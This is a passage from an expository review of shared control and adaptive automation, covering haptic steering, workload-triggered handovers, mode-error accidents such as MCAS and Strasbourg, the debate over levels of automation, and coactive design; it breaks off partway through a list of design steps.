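Real systems tend to guide the driver gently. In *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019) used stiffnesses of about 0.5 to 1.5 newton-metres per radian. The lower value was the ordinary steering stiffness of their simulated car, and they set the upper one just below the point where drivers became dissatisfied. Designers can also cap the torque. In *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020), the motor could produce 70 newton-metres, but the experimenters limited its guidance to 5 newton-metres, and drivers could override it by pushing harder.

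When the driver's and computer's target angles match, the stiffness has no effect. Zwaan and colleagues checked this in a simulation in which driver and controller made identical movements five seconds apart, and the stiffness changed the result only while their target angles differed. But because the spring exerts no torque when the angles match, the driver would still do all the work on a long bend. Zwaan and colleagues therefore added a separate torque that supplied 80% of the effort needed to follow the planned path.

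The driver's arms also act rather like a spring. *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (2020) models the wheel's angle as the result of the driver's and the car's impedance, or how strongly each resists being moved from its desired angle. In the simplest case, the wheel settles at the average of the two desired angles, weighted by stiffness. If the car aims straight ahead with a stiffness of 2 and the driver aims half a radian to the left with a stiffness of 6, the wheel settles at 0.375 radian to the left. If the driver tenses up to a stiffness of 18, it moves to 0.45. Authority can therefore shift within a fraction of a second, without anyone pressing a button.

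### What happens when driver and car disagree

A stiffer wheel keeps the car closer to the system's target path, which helps only if that path is right. Abbink, Mulder and Boer report an experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie in which haptic guidance improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced the demand on drivers' eyes by about 29%. But when the experimenters put obstacles in the lane, drivers with guidance hit more of them than drivers without it, because the wheel kept pulling them back to the centre.

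*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a simulator study with 24 participants, drivers felt less understood by the car when their steering torque conflicted more with the car's.

One remedy is to stiffen the wheel only when the car is in danger. Zwaan and colleagues calculated how soon the car would cross a lane line. The stiffness stayed at its minimum when the crossing was more than two seconds away, then rose smoothly to its maximum at the line. With 14 drivers on narrow stretches of road, this wheel produced less conflict torque than one that was always stiff. They found no significant difference in safety margins, but a test this small could easily have missed one.

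Another remedy is to change the path the computer follows. Abbink, Mulder and Boer describe a system that switched to the next lane when the driver pushed firmly enough and the surroundings allowed it. To the driver, this felt like pushing the car over a small hill, and using the indicator made the hill less steep.

A sudden obstacle is harder because the computer may not be able to determine which side to pass it on. Abbink, Mulder and Boer also report an experiment by Della Penna and colleagues, who reduced the steering wheel's stiffness around the angle that would steer into the obstacle, and could make it negative. A spring with negative stiffness pushes the wheel away from its central angle, so a small movement to the left becomes a larger one. The driver chose the side and the motor helped to complete the turn. With this support, drivers in a simulator crashed less often and responded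 at least 100 milliseconds sooner.

The computer can steer the car to its target angle by stiffening the steering wheel, but stiffening the accelerator pedal only makes it harder to press. If the pedal is too stiff to press, the driver loses control of the speed without the computer gaining it.

### Blending commands in software

A designer can also combine the two commands after they leave the control device. In the simplest version,

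vehicle's command = (1 − *a*) × driver's command + *a* × computer's command,

where *a* is the computer's share. If *a* is 0.6, the driver steers 10 degrees left and the computer steers 5 degrees right, the vehicle receives a command of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 degree left. The driver's hands are still at 10 degrees, and nothing in the wheel explains why the car is hardly turning. To get 10 degrees from the vehicle, the driver would have to turn the wheel by 32.5.

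Abbink and colleagues object that blending gives the machine final authority and doesn't show the driver what the machine is doing unless the designer adds other feedback. If the computer's share varies, the same wheel movement also has different effects at different times, so the driver has to keep adapting. They accept that blending may work well where the automation is always reliable and the driver is unlikely to steer responsibly.

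Sometimes it helps if the person does not feel the machine's contribution. In experimental heart surgery, a remotely operated instrument can follow the heartbeat automatically while the surgeon works from a picture in which the heart appears still. If the surgeon's hands felt every beat, the surgeon would lose the benefit of working as though the heart were still.

### Surgery, wheelchairs and remote arms

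Joint replacement surgery shows the difference between sharing a task and supervising it. In both systems that Abbink and colleagues describe, the surgeon plans which bone to remove. The ROBODOC robot then cuts the bone by itself while the surgeon watches and can stop it. With the RIO arm, the surgeon moves the cutting tool by hand and feels resistance only when it starts to leave the planned area. This boundary, which engineers call a virtual fixture, protects the surrounding tissue.

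A wheelchair that responds to brain signals cannot work this way, because many of its users have little or no voluntary movement. The signals are also slow and unreliable. Abbink and colleagues therefore propose to share decisions instead of forces. The user imagines a movement to request a left turn, and the chair combines the request with sensor data on walls and doorways. To satisfy the communication axiom, the chair has to use sound, vibration or a display to announce the turn early enough for the user to overrule it. A computer can sometimes also detect a characteristic brain signal when the user thinks the chair has made a mistake.

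Other assistive devices change the balance of control during a task. In *One Body, Two Minds*, Koczy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a wearable robotic hand that acts with considerable autonomy while the person and the robot look for an object and grasp it. The person then has most of the control when using the object.

For remote arms, designers have to decide how the guiding force should change with distance. Boulay, Vulliez and Daney (2026), in *Selecting haptic guidance models in teleoperation*, had 20 people photograph plants on the shelves of a mock indoor farm, moving a robot arm with a handle that could push back. They compared three patterns of force with no guidance:

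| Pattern | Force on the operator's hand | Where it worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Grows steadily with distance from a path, reaching 12 newtons at 2 centimetres | Very cluttered spaces |
| Tube | None within 8 centimetres of the path, then a steep rise | Moderate clutter |
| Potential field | A pull towards the target that grows on approach and fades on arrival, with obstacles pushing back | Open spaces |

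No guidance pattern was best everywhere. The potential field made people faster in open space, but in three of the layouts they came closer to obstacles with it than with the spring. In two layouts, Boulay and colleagues deliberately used guidance that ignored an obstacle, and the average force rose while comfort and trust fell. A designer could therefore use a persistently high force as a warning that the guidance is wrong for the situation.

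### The horse and the rider

Once stiffness can vary, people need a simple way to understand who is leading. *Shared and cooperative control of ground and air vehicles* (Flemisch, Canpolat and colleagues, 2017) compares the machine to a well-trained horse. A rider can hold the reins tightly and direct each step, or loosen them and let the horse find its way. Either way, rider and horse can feel each other through the reins.

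| Setting in a car | Who leads | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| Tight rein | The driver | Drives, with assistance and suggestions through the controls |
| Loose rein | The automation | Stays in contact with the controls and starts manoeuvres |
| Secured rein | The automation, temporarily with full control | Observes the traffic |

"Tight rein" and "loose rein" describe the person's grip, so the machine's stiffness is low with a tight rein and high with a loose one. In an aircraft version that Abbink, Mulder and Boer describe, the system switches from a loose rein to a tight one when the pilot keeps up a firm input. The automation may later offer to switch back. The pilot can tell which setting is active from how the controls feel.

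A secured rein no longer meets the 2018 definition of shared control, because the driver has stopped steering. It is closer to monitoring and has the same problem, that the driver may stop paying attention. The comparison also depends on the machine being as competent as a trained horse. A horse is unlikely to walk into a wall when its rider is distracted, but a car might hit an obstacle that its sensors have missed.

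### A survey of 55 systems

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Cimolino and Graham (2022) classified 55 shared-control systems from six fields to map the choices open to designers. They compared the systems by the AI's role (such as supporting the person or doing a task for them), who supervises whom, how each partner influences the other's commands, and whether the system combines the two commands or selects one.

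The answers vary a good deal between fields, as a count from their classification shows:

| Field | Systems | Combine both commands | Only the AI supervises | Only the person supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital games | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Driving | 9 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Creative tools | 12 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Mobility aids | 9 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Remote robots | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Surgery | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

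In the remaining systems, either both partners supervise each other or neither does. The most useful contrast for designers is between cars, which drivers often have to check, and mobility aids such as powered wheelchairs, which check their users' commands and correct them to avoid collisions. Anyone who copies a design from one to the other therefore has to reconsider whether the person, the machine or both should check for the other's mistakes.

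Cimolino and Graham's survey defines shared control more loosely than Abbink and colleagues do. Cimolino and Graham require close cooperation through a common interface, but they include Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot, which drives on the motorway while the driver supervises. Abbink and colleagues would call that traded control. Cimolino and Graham also include a version of *Space Invaders* in which the player moves and the AI shoots, so the two have separate jobs. The survey does not measure which designs work best.

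### What continuous sharing requires

Haptic sharing needs a device that both partners can move. A car's steering wheel serves this purpose, but a chemical plant has hundreds of valves and no single handle. Abbink, Mulder and Boer accept that haptic authority applies mainly to vehicles and robots. Even a good device conveys limited information. Torque on the wheel can show a driver which way to turn, but not that the lane is about to close, so the designer has to add a display or a spoken message for that.

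Both partners also have to act on a similar time scale. A person cannot usefully share a correction that a computer has to make hundreds of times a second. Sending forces back and forth over a connection with unpredictable delays can also make a remote arm unstable. Boulay and colleagues avoided this by calculating the guiding force beside the operator's handle. With the delay of several seconds between the Earth and the Moon, however, even that force would be based on an outdated position of the arm.

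The main drawback of continuous sharing is that the person has to be present all the time. Abbink and colleagues accept that trading control may be better if the machine can reliably recognise when it needs help and give the operator enough time to respond, because the operator can then safely do something else until needed. De Winter and colleagues conclude that sharing suits environments of medium complexity and trading suits simpler ones. Continuous sharing also limits how many machines one person can handle, unless the machines move as a group. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes systems in which one operator directs several robots while the automation keeps them in formation and away from obstacles.

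People can lose practice or alertness even when they stay involved. Abbink and colleagues warn that people can become dependent on haptic guidance, and that guidance of constant strength may even hinder learning because the task feels different without it. In *Shared control impairs cognitive control*, Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues found that people were slower to stop an action when a machine sharing control failed to stop it. A driver with both hands on the wheel may therefore still rely on the car to brake.

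## The view that the division of work should change during operation

Haptic shared control lets a driver and a car shift authority smoothly, but most supervised systems cannot use it. In a control room, the division of work stays as the designer set it unless a person or a computer changes it. Supporters of changing it during operation argue that workload, risk and the operator's condition can all change within minutes.

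Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues for this view using the example of airliners. Pilots usually control both the course and the height during take-off. As they climb, they may keep control of the course and leave the height to the automation. They often hand over both in the cruise, and may take one back for the descent. A designer who had to fix the division for the whole flight would have to choose between automating neither function, both, only the course or only the height, and none of these would be practical.

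Operators also get tired during a shift, and a job they do well at a normal pace may be too much for them under time pressure. Designers can't tell from a list of what people do better than machines, like the one Fitts published, whether a particular operator can still do a job late in a night shift.

A fixed division of work also has to suit both busy and quiet periods. If the designer automates enough for the busiest ten minutes, the operator may have almost nothing to do for the rest of the shift. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal of adaptive automation as keeping the operator's workload within a proper range, with more automation in busy periods and less in quiet ones.

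### Who may change the division

Automation is called adaptive if the machine changes its own share of the work during operation, and adaptable if the person makes the change. A car that brakes by itself when the driver has not reacted is adaptive, while an autopilot that only the pilot can switch on is adaptable. Usage varies. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, uses "adaptive" for both and treats the operator's command as one more trigger for a change.

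Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, set out to sharpen the distinctions between these terms. The boiler from earlier sections shows why three of them need separating:

- The **level of automation** is, as before, how much of a job the computer does.
- **Allocation authority** is the power to change who does what.
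- **Adaptive control** is an engineering term for a controller that retunes itself as the process changes. If the pump weakens, the controller may learn to open the valve further for the same drop in water level, but the operator's job stays the same.

The level of automation and the authority to change it can therefore vary separately. For example, an autopilot may fly the whole cruise at a high level of automation while only the pilot has the authority to engage it or switch it off.

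In 1988 the engineer William Rouse pointed out a drawback of letting people decide when to automate a task. Someone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it. The experiments that Inagaki reviews had mixed results. In one, people managed a set of resources more efficiently if they could decide for themselves when to automate a separate tracking task. In others, leaving the decision to people seemed to work less well when workload could jump without warning, and tired people were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to.

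Adaptable automation therefore seems best for changes that people can see coming, such as the start of a descent. The case for giving the computer authority to reallocate work is stronger when the change is sudden or affects the operator's judgement, since exhausted operators may be slow to notice their own exhaustion.

### What triggers a change

If the computer is to change the division, it needs a rule for when to do so. Researchers have tried four main kinds of trigger:

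| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Events | An incoming missile puts a ship's defences into automatic operation | The same event may overload one operator and not another |
| Measured performance | An operator misses several alarms in a row | The computer responds only after performance has dropped |
| Physiological signals | Heart rate, pupil size or brain waves suggest overload | The signals fluctuate, and people may dislike constant measurement |
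| Models of the operator | A program compares a pilot's actions with known plans to infer what the pilot is trying to do | Good models are hard to build and may not fit the individual |

Events are the easiest to use, because the computer only has to detect something in the process. Physiological signals give more information about the person and can be measured when the person isn't visibly doing anything, which is useful when the job is mainly to watch. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* describes studies in which air traffic controllers received different amounts of help depending on their brain signals, and performed better when this system was on.

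A signal is useful as a trigger only if it predicts how well the person is about to perform. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) note in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* that few researchers have tested whether changes in a person's workload, fatigue or trust predict how well that person takes over when automation fails.

Every automatic trigger also creates a control problem, because reassigning the work affects what the computer is measuring. Suppose a computer scores a controller's workload from 0 to 100 and takes over some of the work whenever the score exceeds 70. In heavy traffic, the controller's score is 80, so the computer takes over part of the job and the score falls to 50. Since that is below 70, the computer hands the work back, the score returns to 80 and the cycle starts again.

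The usual engineering cure is to use two thresholds, so that the computer takes work over above 70 but returns it only below, say, 35. The score of 50 then leaves the automation on. When traffic eases and the score drops to 34, handing the work back raises it to about 64, which is too low to trigger another change. In general,

upper threshold − lower threshold ≥ workload that the automation removes.

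Here the gap is 35 points and the automation removes 30, which leaves five points for random variation in the measurements. A designer can also set a minimum time between changes. Both methods slow the system's response, so the operator may have to cope without help for longer.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2013) calls alternating between manual and automatic control a problematic long-term strategy because each handover takes effort. Inagaki reports an experiment in which Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that very short cycles disrupted performance.

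### Ten minutes of manual control

A temporary return to manual work may help even when the operator is coping, by restoring attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation. Participants steered to follow a target and managed fuel by hand, while an automated system looked after the engine gauges. They also had to notice when that system failed. Each person did three 30-minute sessions under one of these arrangements:

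- **Scheduled return.** Everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then gave it back.
- **Return if needed.** People took it over for the same ten minutes, but only if they had been detecting too few failures.
- **No return.** The engine task stayed automated throughout.

During the first 40 minutes with the automation, all groups were poor at detecting its failures. The two groups that then returned to manual control for ten minutes detected significantly more failures than before once the task was automated again. Because a fixed schedule worked, a designer might get this benefit without measuring operators' brain waves.

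The effect may depend on how long the manual spell lasts. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, gave 27 students repeated five-minute spells of manual control and compared them with 27 students who had none. Detection and response times improved during the manual spells, but the improvement did not last once the automation resumed. Five minutes may be too short. But Jones also varied the automation's reliability from 30% to 90%, with only nine people in each condition, so the two experiments do not show whether the length of the spells was the cause.

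*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies that compared a changing division of work with fixed automation or manual control, and found moderate benefits. Task performance improved by about 0.35 standard deviations, which would put the average person with a changing division ahead of roughly 64% of the comparison group. The benefit was about 0.30 standard deviations for handling failures and related measures of safety, and 0.50 for workload. Changes triggered by the operator's state worked best, followed by those triggered by events. Changes triggered by measured performance gave the smallest and least consistent gains. Some people seem to find it stressful when a machine takes over because they have made a mistake.

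Some of the comparisons behind these averages were with manual control, so the averages do not show that a changing division of work is better than a good fixed one. They also combine results from adaptive and adaptable systems. Only two of the studies tested whether people could still do the job by hand afterwards, and their results were mixed.

### Delegation by playbook

Adaptable automation becomes more attractive if changing the division of work takes little effort. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) proposes a method borrowed from sports teams, whose captains can call a named play because every player already knows what it involves. A supervisor would likewise call a named plan and add as much detail as the situation required.

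Someone supervising four search drones after a flood might simply tell the computer to "search the valley" and let it choose the drones, routes and heights. With more time, the supervisor might specify that drones 1 and 2 search only north of the river, and leave the rest to the computer. The supervisor could also set every point on each drone's route, which is close to manual control.

For this to work, the person and the computer need what Miller and Parasuraman call a shared hierarchical task model. An instruction such as "Search the valley" has to break down into the same smaller tasks for both, such as flying there, sweeping the area and reporting what the cameras show. The supervisor can then give instructions at any level of the hierarchy. Miller and Parasuraman built a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions.

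*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments that tested the idea with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Some could only call plays, some could only send robots to points on the map, and some could do both. Teams did better when their supervisors could do both, which suggests that people used plays for routine moves and took direct control when no play fitted. The advantage shrank with eight robots, perhaps because deciding how to control each robot added to the supervisor's workload.

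A playbook therefore reduces Rouse's problem but does not remove it. Calling a play takes seconds, but if the situation matches none of the plays, the supervisor has to give detailed instructions when there is least time for them.

The label "play" also does not show who has the authority. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) includes a level called "play delegation" in its scale of automation levels for naval drones. At that level, the person sets goals and constraints, but the automation selects the play and the person has a limited time to veto it.

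### Interventions that the machine starts

Some emergencies leave a person no time to call for help. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second will hit it in two seconds. Automatic emergency braking calculates this time from sensor data and applies the brakes if the driver has not done enough. Some combat aircraft have a similar system for avoiding the ground. Inagaki describes how the computer first warns the pilot to pull up, then takes control and flies the aircraft clear if the pilot does not pull up hard. This arrangement is a timed veto, level 6 on Sheridan's scale.

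Inagaki also analysed a case where authority should change within seconds. If an engine fails during take-off, the crew should stop if the aircraft is below a calculated decision speed and continue if it is above. They have only a second or two to recognise the failure, decide and act. Inagaki compared the expected losses when the pilot decides with those when the computer decides, allowing for false alarms and for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below the decision speed, because there is time to think. Close to that speed, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate. In between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

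O'Hara and Higgins report that Inagaki and Sheridan suggested operators can accept a machine that does something they failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. Emergency braking normally does what the driver failed to do, while a system that repeatedly undoes a pilot's commands stops the pilot from doing what they want.

The Boeing 737 MAX had such a system, a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal tail to push the nose down during manual flight. Boeing added it because the aircraft's engines, which were larger and mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, tended to lift the nose at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

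On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain used switches on the control wheel to raise it again. Five seconds after the captain released the switches, MCAS could act again. It did so more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, so the crew had to work out what was happening while trying to keep the nose up. In March 2019, a faulty reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

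Unlike the ground-avoidance system, MCAS gave the pilots no warning and no chance to act first. It also treated a single sensor's reading as proof of an emergency. When two sensors disagree, the computer cannot tell which is wrong, so it should not act on either. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

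Taking away all of the computer's authority to act on its own would also have drawbacks. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded immediately to a warning that they were approaching high ground. They applied full thrust but did not retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that they had extended earlier to descend, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that a mechanism that retracted the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash. Pilots would hardly ever want full thrust and speed brakes together, so the computer would have been completing the crew's action instead of opposing it.

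### Mode errors

The main objection to changing the division of work during operation is that people lose track of it. A mode error is an action that would be right in another automation mode but is wrong in the active one. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots' use of cockpit automation in the 1990s, argued that such errors become harder to avoid when automation has many modes and can switch between them without a direct command. O'Hara and Higgins also cite research showing that operators monitor mode changes poorly and are often unaware of them. Adaptive automation adds more such changes.

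The crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992 shows how much can depend on the active mode. To begin a descent, pilots dialled a number into the autopilot, which treated it as an angle or a vertical speed depending on the mode selected with a separate button. The crew probably wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, where the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute. The display showed "-3.3" in angle mode and "-33" in vertical-speed mode.

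At an illustrative ground speed of 150 knots, an aircraft covers about 15,200 feet per minute horizontally. The two commands then give very different descents:

| Mode | Command | Descent rate | Descent angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 3.3 degrees | 15,200 × tan 3.3° ≈ 880 feet per minute | 3.3 degrees |
| Vertical speed | 3,300 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute | About 12 degrees |

After one minute, the aircraft would be about 2,400 feet lower than the crew expected. At Strasbourg, the aircraft hit a ridge in cloud and darkness, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Investigators could not prove that the crew had confused the modes, and also considered that the pilots might have dialled the wrong value. As Inagaki notes, the flight displays held clues that the descent was much steeper than planned.

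In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally put the autopilot into go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilot still wanted to land and pushed the nose down. The autopilot compensated by commanding a stronger climb, and the pilot pushed harder. According to Inagaki, the pilot knew that the autopilot was in go-around mode but did not follow the right procedure to cancel it.

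Designers have several remedies, and the two crashes show where each could fail:

- **Annunciation** means showing the active mode clearly, preferably with the reason for any change. After Strasbourg, Airbus changed the display to show vertical speed in four digits, so that "-3300" no longer resembles "-3.3". But a clearer display would not have told the pilot at Nagoya how to leave the mode.
- **Confirmation** means asking the person before a change or an unusual command takes effect. A computer could query a descent of 3,300 feet per minute close to the ground. If it also queried ordinary commands, crews would soon confirm them without reading.
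- **Fewer modes** leave less to confuse. Removing one of the two descent modes would have prevented this particular error, but pilots would have lost a function that some approaches call for.
- **User-held authority** means that only the person can change the mode. This prevents unannounced changes by the computer, but in both crashes the crew's own inputs had set the mode.

Van Tuijn and colleagues combine several of these remedies in their design for naval drones. The display shows whether an action needs a human decision, and designers can lock critical actions so that nobody can switch them to autonomous execution during a mission. However, their "human-approved" mode also lets the system proceed when a visible countdown expires, so the operator has only a veto unless the designer removes the countdown.

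### Choosing the level with formal models

Designers can also calculate in advance when the division should change, though the answer depends on what they want to optimise. Inagaki describes a simulation by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki of a leak in a nuclear plant's steam generator, in which operators had to shut off the flow of coolant through a pipe. The expected completion time was shortest at level 6, where the operator could veto the computer's action, but mental workload was lowest at level 7, where the computer acted and then informed the operator.

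*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* goes further and tries to prove that a set of switching rules is safe. The method treats driving as a game between the car's controller and its driver:

1. A simulated driver, built on a psychological theory of how people perceive and decide, follows another car and chooses when to speed up or brake.
2. A learning program gives this driver many sequences of following distances and condenses the responses into a simpler model. In the test case, the model had 13 states and 52 possible transitions between them.
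3. Another program searches for a strategy that lets the controller avoid a collision whatever the modelled driver does.
4. If there is no such strategy, the designer improves the model or gives the controller more ways to act, and the search begins again.

In the test, the successful strategy did nothing when the gap was safe, gave a hint when the risk was low and braked when a collision was close. From this, the designer can see how much authority the controller needs. But the guarantee applies only to the modelled driver. The test involved no real people, and a real driver might pay less attention after months of reliable braking, which would change the behaviour the proof assumes.

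Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, propose a simpler calculation that a car could repeat throughout a drive. They object that fixed SAE levels do little to help driver and car cooperate in real time. For a given driving environment, they estimate what fraction of the necessary resources the driver and the car each lack, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and combine the two:

cumulative deficit = driver's deficit + car's deficit − 1.

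If an alert driver lacks 0.3 and the car lacks 0.5, the result is −0.2, so together they have more than they need. If the driver becomes drowsy and lacks 0.7, the result rises to 0.2, and the car should make a safe stop before the result reaches that level. Halin and colleagues have not yet shown how to measure these quantities, and they assume that driver and car cooperate perfectly. The sum also doesn't account for which abilities each one has. An alert driver and a capable car might have more than they need by this calculation and still both miss the same cyclist.

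## The view that design should start from how people and machines depend on each other

Erik Hollnagel, David Woods, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and others argue that designers should start from how people and machines depend on each other. They say that asking only who does what overlooks the coordination work that automation creates. A list of what a driver and a car can each do, for example, leaves out how they help each other. The driver may see a cyclist that the car has missed, but needs some way of knowing that the car has missed it.

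Hollnagel and Woods developed the basis for this view in the early 1980s. They treat a person and a machine as one unit, a joint cognitive system, and study how well that unit keeps a process under control. Suppose a boiler starts to leak. An operator who runs it by hand has to keep opening the valve further to hold the water level, and so learns that something is wrong. If an automatic controller opens the valve instead, the level looks normal until the valve can open no further. The operator doesn't learn that the valve has been opening, even though the operator and the controller have both done their jobs.

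Woods and Klaus Christoffersen used the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a person's job without changing the rest of the work. Automating the valve gives the operator the new job of checking how hard the controller is working, which requires a display that shows this.

In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004), Klein, Feltovich and colleagues argue that coordination depends on people being able to predict one another. Two people can carry a sofa downstairs because each can feel the other's movements and guess the next one. A machine that gives no sign of what it is about to do is a poor partner because people can't predict it in this way.

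### What a busy person can use

The help a person can use also depends on how much control they have over events. Hollnagel distinguished four degrees of control. In scrambled control, a person's next action is close to random. In opportunistic control, they react to whatever stands out. In tactical control, they follow a known procedure, and in strategic control, they look further ahead and weigh larger goals.

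Feigh and Pritchett, in *Design of Multi-mode Support Systems for Airline Operations*, applied this to the managers who rearrange an airline's flights after bad weather or breakdowns. One manager may oversee 40 to 50 departures an hour. On a quiet day, the manager can compare several plans with colleagues. On a bad day, the manager may simply run the whole fleet an hour late. Feigh and Pritchett proposed different help for each condition, leaving out scrambled control:

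| Degree of control | The manager's situation | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Plenty of time to gather information | Generate plans and compare them by cost, delays and other measures |
| Tactical | Enough time for a routine procedure | Support the procedure, warn when it no longer applies and check the result |
| Opportunistic | Barely enough time | Highlight the flight in most trouble and let the manager delay or cancel it with one click |

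A program that calculates the best schedule is therefore least useful on the worst days, when the manager has no time to describe the problem to it or check its answer. Automating more when people are busy can work for well-defined steps, such as carrying out a cancellation, but handing the computer the whole problem may add work. Feigh and Pritchett planned to let managers choose the type of help, because they had found no outward sign that a computer could use to determine how much control a manager had. Their paper proposes the software but does not test it.

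### The dispute over levels of automation

Supporters of this view think that levels of automation draw designers' attention to the machine and away from such questions. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US secretary of defense, reached the same conclusion in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the Department of Defense had funded, and recommended that the department abandon the levels. It had three main objections:

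- One number hides many functions. A drone may navigate by itself while one person studies its video and another decides where to send it next, and the mixture may change between take-off, search and landing.
- Levels say little about coordination. Developers who used them as a road map added functions to the computer and neglected the displays and tools that people needed to work with it. The resulting machines coped badly with surprises, and the armed forces needed extra staff to fill the gaps.
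- A scale that ends in full autonomy suggests that people become less involved as machines improve. The board replied that people supervise every system to some degree, and that no machine is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is.

The board's staffing figures show how much human work "unmanned" aircraft can require. The armed forces had expected to keep 20 drone patrols in the air, but demand grew to 85, around the clock. It was not unusual for 170 people to support a single patrol. The board blamed demands that exceeded what the system was designed for, so the figures don't show that levels of autonomy caused the heavy staffing.

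The board rejected the scale of levels and wanted designers to examine three things instead: what each user needs, from the drone's operator to the mission commander; how the work changes during a mission; and what each improvement makes worse elsewhere in the system. For example, software that finds the best route for expected conditions may make it harder to change the plan when conditions change. Bornstein (2015) repeated the recommendation in a department briefing, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*. But the board kept function allocation, still telling designers to assign each cognitive function to a person or a computer.

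In *Unsafe At Any Level*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga make a similar case against the SAE driving levels. They compare a level 2 driver to a worker whose only teammate has all the instructions and may stop at any moment without warning. The worker must then finish the job at once and take the blame if it goes wrong. They call this leftover allocation, because the designer automates whatever the technology allows and gives the person the rest. They want designers to ask "how to work together" as well as "who does what".

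SAE answers that its standard only classifies systems and "imposes no requirements" on their design. According to Canellas and Haga, Sheridan repeated in 2018 that the 1978 scale was not design guidance, and named the official car levels as an example of levels that do not suit their context. This defends the scale against the charge of giving bad advice, but designers still have to look for advice elsewhere.

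Other researchers want to improve the levels. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), Kaber treats them as a basis for conceptual design, the early stage when a team sketches what a system might do. A scale helps then because the team can compare an approval design with a veto design before anyone writes software. Kaber adds that designers need descriptions of how people respond at each level before they can work out the details. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Wickens argues that a revised model of the trade-offs between levels could meet some of Kaber's concerns. But in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, Jamieson and Skraaning found that such models were little help in predicting how people performed. A later section covers this dispute.

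The objection about one number applies to how people later used the levels, not to the original single-decision scale or the four-stage model. The objection about coordination is harder to answer because it holds even for one decision. Suppose a computer asks the operator to approve switching to the standby pump. One display shows only "yes" and "no" buttons, while another also shows that a maintenance crew has taken the standby pump apart. Both designs are at level 5, but only an operator with the second display is likely to refuse.

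### Coactive design, step by step

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a method for finding out what such a display has to show. It defines capacity as everything a person or machine needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills and resources such as time or battery power. A dependency is hard if the work cannot go ahead without help, and soft if help would only make it faster or more reliable. For example, a robot that cannot open a door has a hard dependency on someone who can. It has a soft dependency on a colleague who warns it that the floor is wet.

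Meeting one dependency often creates another. A blind person may rely on a guide dog to find a safe path, but then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Johnson and colleagues sort the resulting needs into three kinds, which apply to person and machine alike:

- **Observability** means that each can see what matters about the other's condition and what the other knows about the task and surroundings.
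- **Predictability** means that each acts predictably enough for the other to plan around it.
- **Directability** means that each can influence the other, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

Designers should provide enough of each to support the work. More is not always better, since too much information can be as harmful as too little. The method itself has six steps:

1. Break the task into parts and list the capacities that each part requires.
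2. List the possible teams for each part, with one member performing it and the others supporting.
3. Rate each performer as reliable, less than fully reliable, partly capable or incapable. Rate each supporter by whether their help would be essential, would improve reliability, would improve efficiency or is impossible.
4. Look for places where one member can make up for another's weakness, or where two members could both do the job, and choose which of these relationships to support.
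5. For each relationship, work out what each member must be able to observe, predict and direct.
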